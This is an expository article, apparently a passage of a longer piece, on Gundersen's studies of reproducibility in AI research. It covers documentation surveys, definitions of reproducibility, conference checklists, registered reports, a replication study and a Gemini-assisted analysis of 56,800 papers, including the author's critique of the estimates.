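The mean score was 0.24, and no paper documented every item. A paper with two of the five method items, one of the four data items and two of the seven experiment items would have been above average, with a score of (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.29) / 3, or about 0.31. Only 8% of the papers came with the code of the method, about a third came with the test data, and 5% had an explicit hypothesis. The mean score rose from 0.21 for the 2013 and 2014 papers to 0.27 for those of 2016.

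Gundersen and Kjensmo concluded that most results at these conferences were irreproducible, but the survey can't establish that because they did not try to reproduce any. They also counted only explicit statements, so a paper got no credit for an obvious hypothesis that it didn't label as one. The scores measure how much a second team would have to guess.

### What counts as reproducing a result?

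Researchers also disagreed about what "reproducible" meant. Gundersen (2020) compared more than a dozen definitions and proposed his own in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, which a Royal Society journal published in 2021. By his definition, independent investigators must be able to reach the same conclusions from the original team's documentation. Researchers who rerun their own experiment show only that it is repeatable.

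The definition depends on conclusions, so the two teams' numbers may differ. Suppose a team reports that program A labels images more accurately than program B. If a second team gets exactly the same labels, the experiment is "outcome reproducible". If some labels differ but A is still more accurate by the same calculation, it is "analysis reproducible". If the second team measures accuracy in another way and still finds A better, it is "interpretation reproducible".

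The documentation can be text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. When researchers share more, others can reproduce their results more easily, but a successful reproduction shows less, because running the original code on the original data confirms the conclusion only for that code and those data. A team that reaches the same conclusion with its own program and newly collected data shows that it holds more widely.

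Gundersen therefore sees little value in having someone else run the same program on the same hardware. Changing the computer or the supporting software is a more useful test. He and two students, Saeid Shamsaliei and Richard Isdahl, compared several machine learning platforms, and he reports that identical code could give significantly different results on them.

### From advice to checklists

At the 2018 AAAI conference, Gundersen proposed a joint paper to Aha and Yolanda Gil. Gil is a research professor at the University of Southern California and a former president of AAAI, and Aha directs the US Navy's centre for applied AI research. Their paper, *On Reproducible AI*, gives authors a checklist of 23 recommendations (they count 20). Ten are about data and code, which authors should put in a public repository with a description, a licence, a permanent address and a proper citation. Three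 are about explaining the method, and the other ten cover the experiment, from stating the hypothesis and expected outcome to specifying the hardware. Authors who cannot comply, for example because their data are confidential, should say why.

The three also explained that authors document so little because the original team does the extra work while other researchers get much of the benefit. Being vague can even help the original team, because a method looks more general if somebody reproduces it with little guidance. The three therefore listed advantages for authors, such as more citations, and urged AAAI's editors and conference chairs to add the recommendations to their review forms.

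NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2019, followed by AAAI and IJCAI in 2021 and the machine learning conference ICML in 2023. Gundersen says in his CV that the 2018 paper "strongly influenced" the checklists of AAAI, IJCAI and the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), which Gundersen co-wrote, compares the checklists and provides some support for this. The AAAI and IJCAI checklists include pseudocode, as the 2018 paper had recommended, while those of NeurIPS and ICML do not. But AAAI and IJCAI also had the earlier NeurIPS checklist as a model.

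His part in applying such rules is clearest at JAIR, where he has been electronic publishing editor since 2021. In 2024 he, Malte Helmert and Holger Hoos published an article on four mechanisms the journal had adopted to improve reproducibility. JAIR now requires authors to fill out a checklist. Gundersen joined AAAI's publications committee in 2021, the year the conference introduced its form, but his CV lists no role in drafting or running the form.

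### Registered reports

Authors already know their results when they fill out a checklist, and they may have picked the hypothesis or the analysis to suit those results. Registered reports are a way to prevent this. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses and planned analysis for peer review before they run the experiment. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, as long as the authors keep to the plan.

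The usual case for registered reports is about incentives. As the psychologist Chris Chambers argued in *What's next for Registered Reports?* (2019), publication in prestigious journals and career success depend mostly on results, the one part of a study that should be beyond a scientist's control, so eye-catching findings win out over negative or complicated ones. Works in Progress' *Doing science backwards* cites a comparison by Anne Scheel, who found positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of registered reports, though the article cautions that 44% is not simply the realistic rate. The rate in AI is close to that of ordinary psychology papers. Coakley and colleagues found positive results in 377 (94%) of the 400 papers in the 2018 survey.

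Gundersen (2021) supported registered reports, despite titling his *AI Magazine* column *The Case Against Registered Reports*. He considered six reasons why AI might not need them and rejected each. One was that AI research is mostly theoretical, but 81% of the papers in his survey were experimental. Another was that AI research is already rigorous, but he cited studies in which researchers could not confirm published progress, for instance in recommender systems.

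He acknowledged that registered reports are no use for theory, or for exploratory work that has no hypothesis yet. He recommended them for journals because most AI conferences have a single deadline, which leaves no time for the extra round of review. Of the 20 top-ranked AI journals he checked, 18 encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. The main AI conferences publish thousands of papers a year, so his proposal would leave much of the field unchanged.

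### Repeating the experiments

Gundersen's earlier studies examined what researchers wrote down about their experiments. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 AAAI conference, tested whether this documentation mattered by trying to repeat the experiments. The team took the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team could not get, which left 22. Seven of these had both code and data available, and the other 15 had only data. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the original authors, because the documentation should have been enough.

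The team defined an experiment as one method run on one set of data, and most papers contained several. They counted a paper as a full success if every experiment they completed gave the same numbers or led to the same conclusion, and as a partial success if only some did.

| Shared by the authors | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
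| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Six of 7 papers (86%) with code and data were full or partial successes, compared with 5 of 15 (33%) with data only. This count is lenient. In one full success, the team had completed only one of the paper's ten experiments. In one partial success, one of the paper's 68 experiments matched and about seven did not. But counting only full successes makes the contrast larger, at 71% and 7%.

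The 33% also depends on the time limit. For three of the five papers with no result, the team ran out of time, so the figure partly measures how much a small team can rebuild in a working week. Edward Raff, working largely alone over several years, had reproduced 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. Gundersen and colleagues think that figure is too high for the field as a whole, because Raff chose papers related to his own software library and got better with practice. They also say the 2018 survey estimated reproducibility at 26%, but that number was the average share of method items that authors had documented, and nobody had tried to reproduce those papers.

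The quality of the shared code hardly seemed to matter. The team could usually cope with missing parts and poor documentation, as long as they could read the code. Problems with the data were more serious. In five cases the data set online did not match the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. The team also failed in all four cases where the authors had not explained how they divided the data between training and testing.

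This doesn't prove that sharing code makes a result reproducible, because researchers who share code may also be more careful. But a second team with the code has far less to guess about the implementation, which 12 of the 22 papers described ambiguously.

### From 22 papers to 56,800

Gundersen returned to documentation in the 2026 study, working with his doctoral student Kevin Coakley and with Thijs Snelleman and Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University. They collected 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one and answer questions about it. They estimated that feeding in the text would cost about $220.

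The team used the 400 papers that Kjensmo and Gundersen had scored to refine the questions, then checked Gemini's answers for 160 papers by hand. The answers were correct for 93% of these papers on code, 94% on data, and 80% on whether the authors had described the experimental setup.

About 92% of the papers were experimental. Among these, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%.

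Coakley and colleagues then applied the success rates from the replication study. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data, 27% had only open data, and 9% used closed data:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

They therefore estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers were reproducible, which is coincidentally also the share with code and data. The same calculation for 2014 gives 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33, or 28%.

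The weak point is the two success rates, which come from 7 and 15 papers. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with data only. The estimates change a good deal within those ranges:

| Success rates used | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published (86% and 33%) | 28% | 64% |
| Both at the low end (49% and 15%) | 14% | 35% |
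| Both at the high end (97% and 58%) | 44% | 78% |
| Full successes only (71% and 7%) | 12% | 48% |

The estimated rise is more certain than the estimated level. Even if only 49% of papers with code could be reproduced, and as many as 58% of papers without it, the estimate would still rise from just under 40% to 47%. But this assumes that the rates stayed the same for a decade, and they come from famous papers published between 2012 and 2016.

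Gemini checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, so papers with dead links or incomplete repositories counted as sharing code, whereas the replication team had the actual code. This probably makes the estimate too high. The calculation also counts all papers with closed data as irreproducible, which lowers the estimate, although their actual rate is unknown. Excluding them would give 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024.

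### Did the checklists help?

Documentation was improving before the conferences introduced their checklists. To see whether the checklists sped this up, Coakley and colleagues compared how fast the share of papers documenting each of seven items grew before and after the change at each of the five conferences. Four had introduced checklists, while ICLR had only an optional statement. Growth was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, fewer than the half expected by chance. At AAAI, for instance, the share of papers with open code rose by 4.5 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 4.4 after it.

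Most of the improvement therefore probably came from a wider change in researchers' habits, which may also have led to the checklists. Gundersen had expected otherwise. In the replication study, he and his colleagues still thought that checklists had probably made AI research more reproducible.

This test may have missed some effects of the forms. Documentation of an item can't increase much if most authors already document it, the data covered only two years after ICML introduced its checklist, and authors who filled out the NeurIPS form in 2019 may have started documenting the same items in papers for other conferences.

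The one clear exception is hardware. The share of papers specifying it began to rise faster at all five conferences, and at NeurIPS the increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. But the replication team had not found computing infrastructure to be important for success, so this gain may matter little.

The estimate for 2024 would rise from 64% to 78% if researchers shared the code for the 27% of papers that have only open data, and 86% of those papers then proved reproducible. The conferences ask authors about code in their checklists but do not require them to publish it. Gundersen and his colleagues on the replication study suggest requiring authors to justify withholding code or data, and letting conferences summarily reject papers if the reasons are poor.
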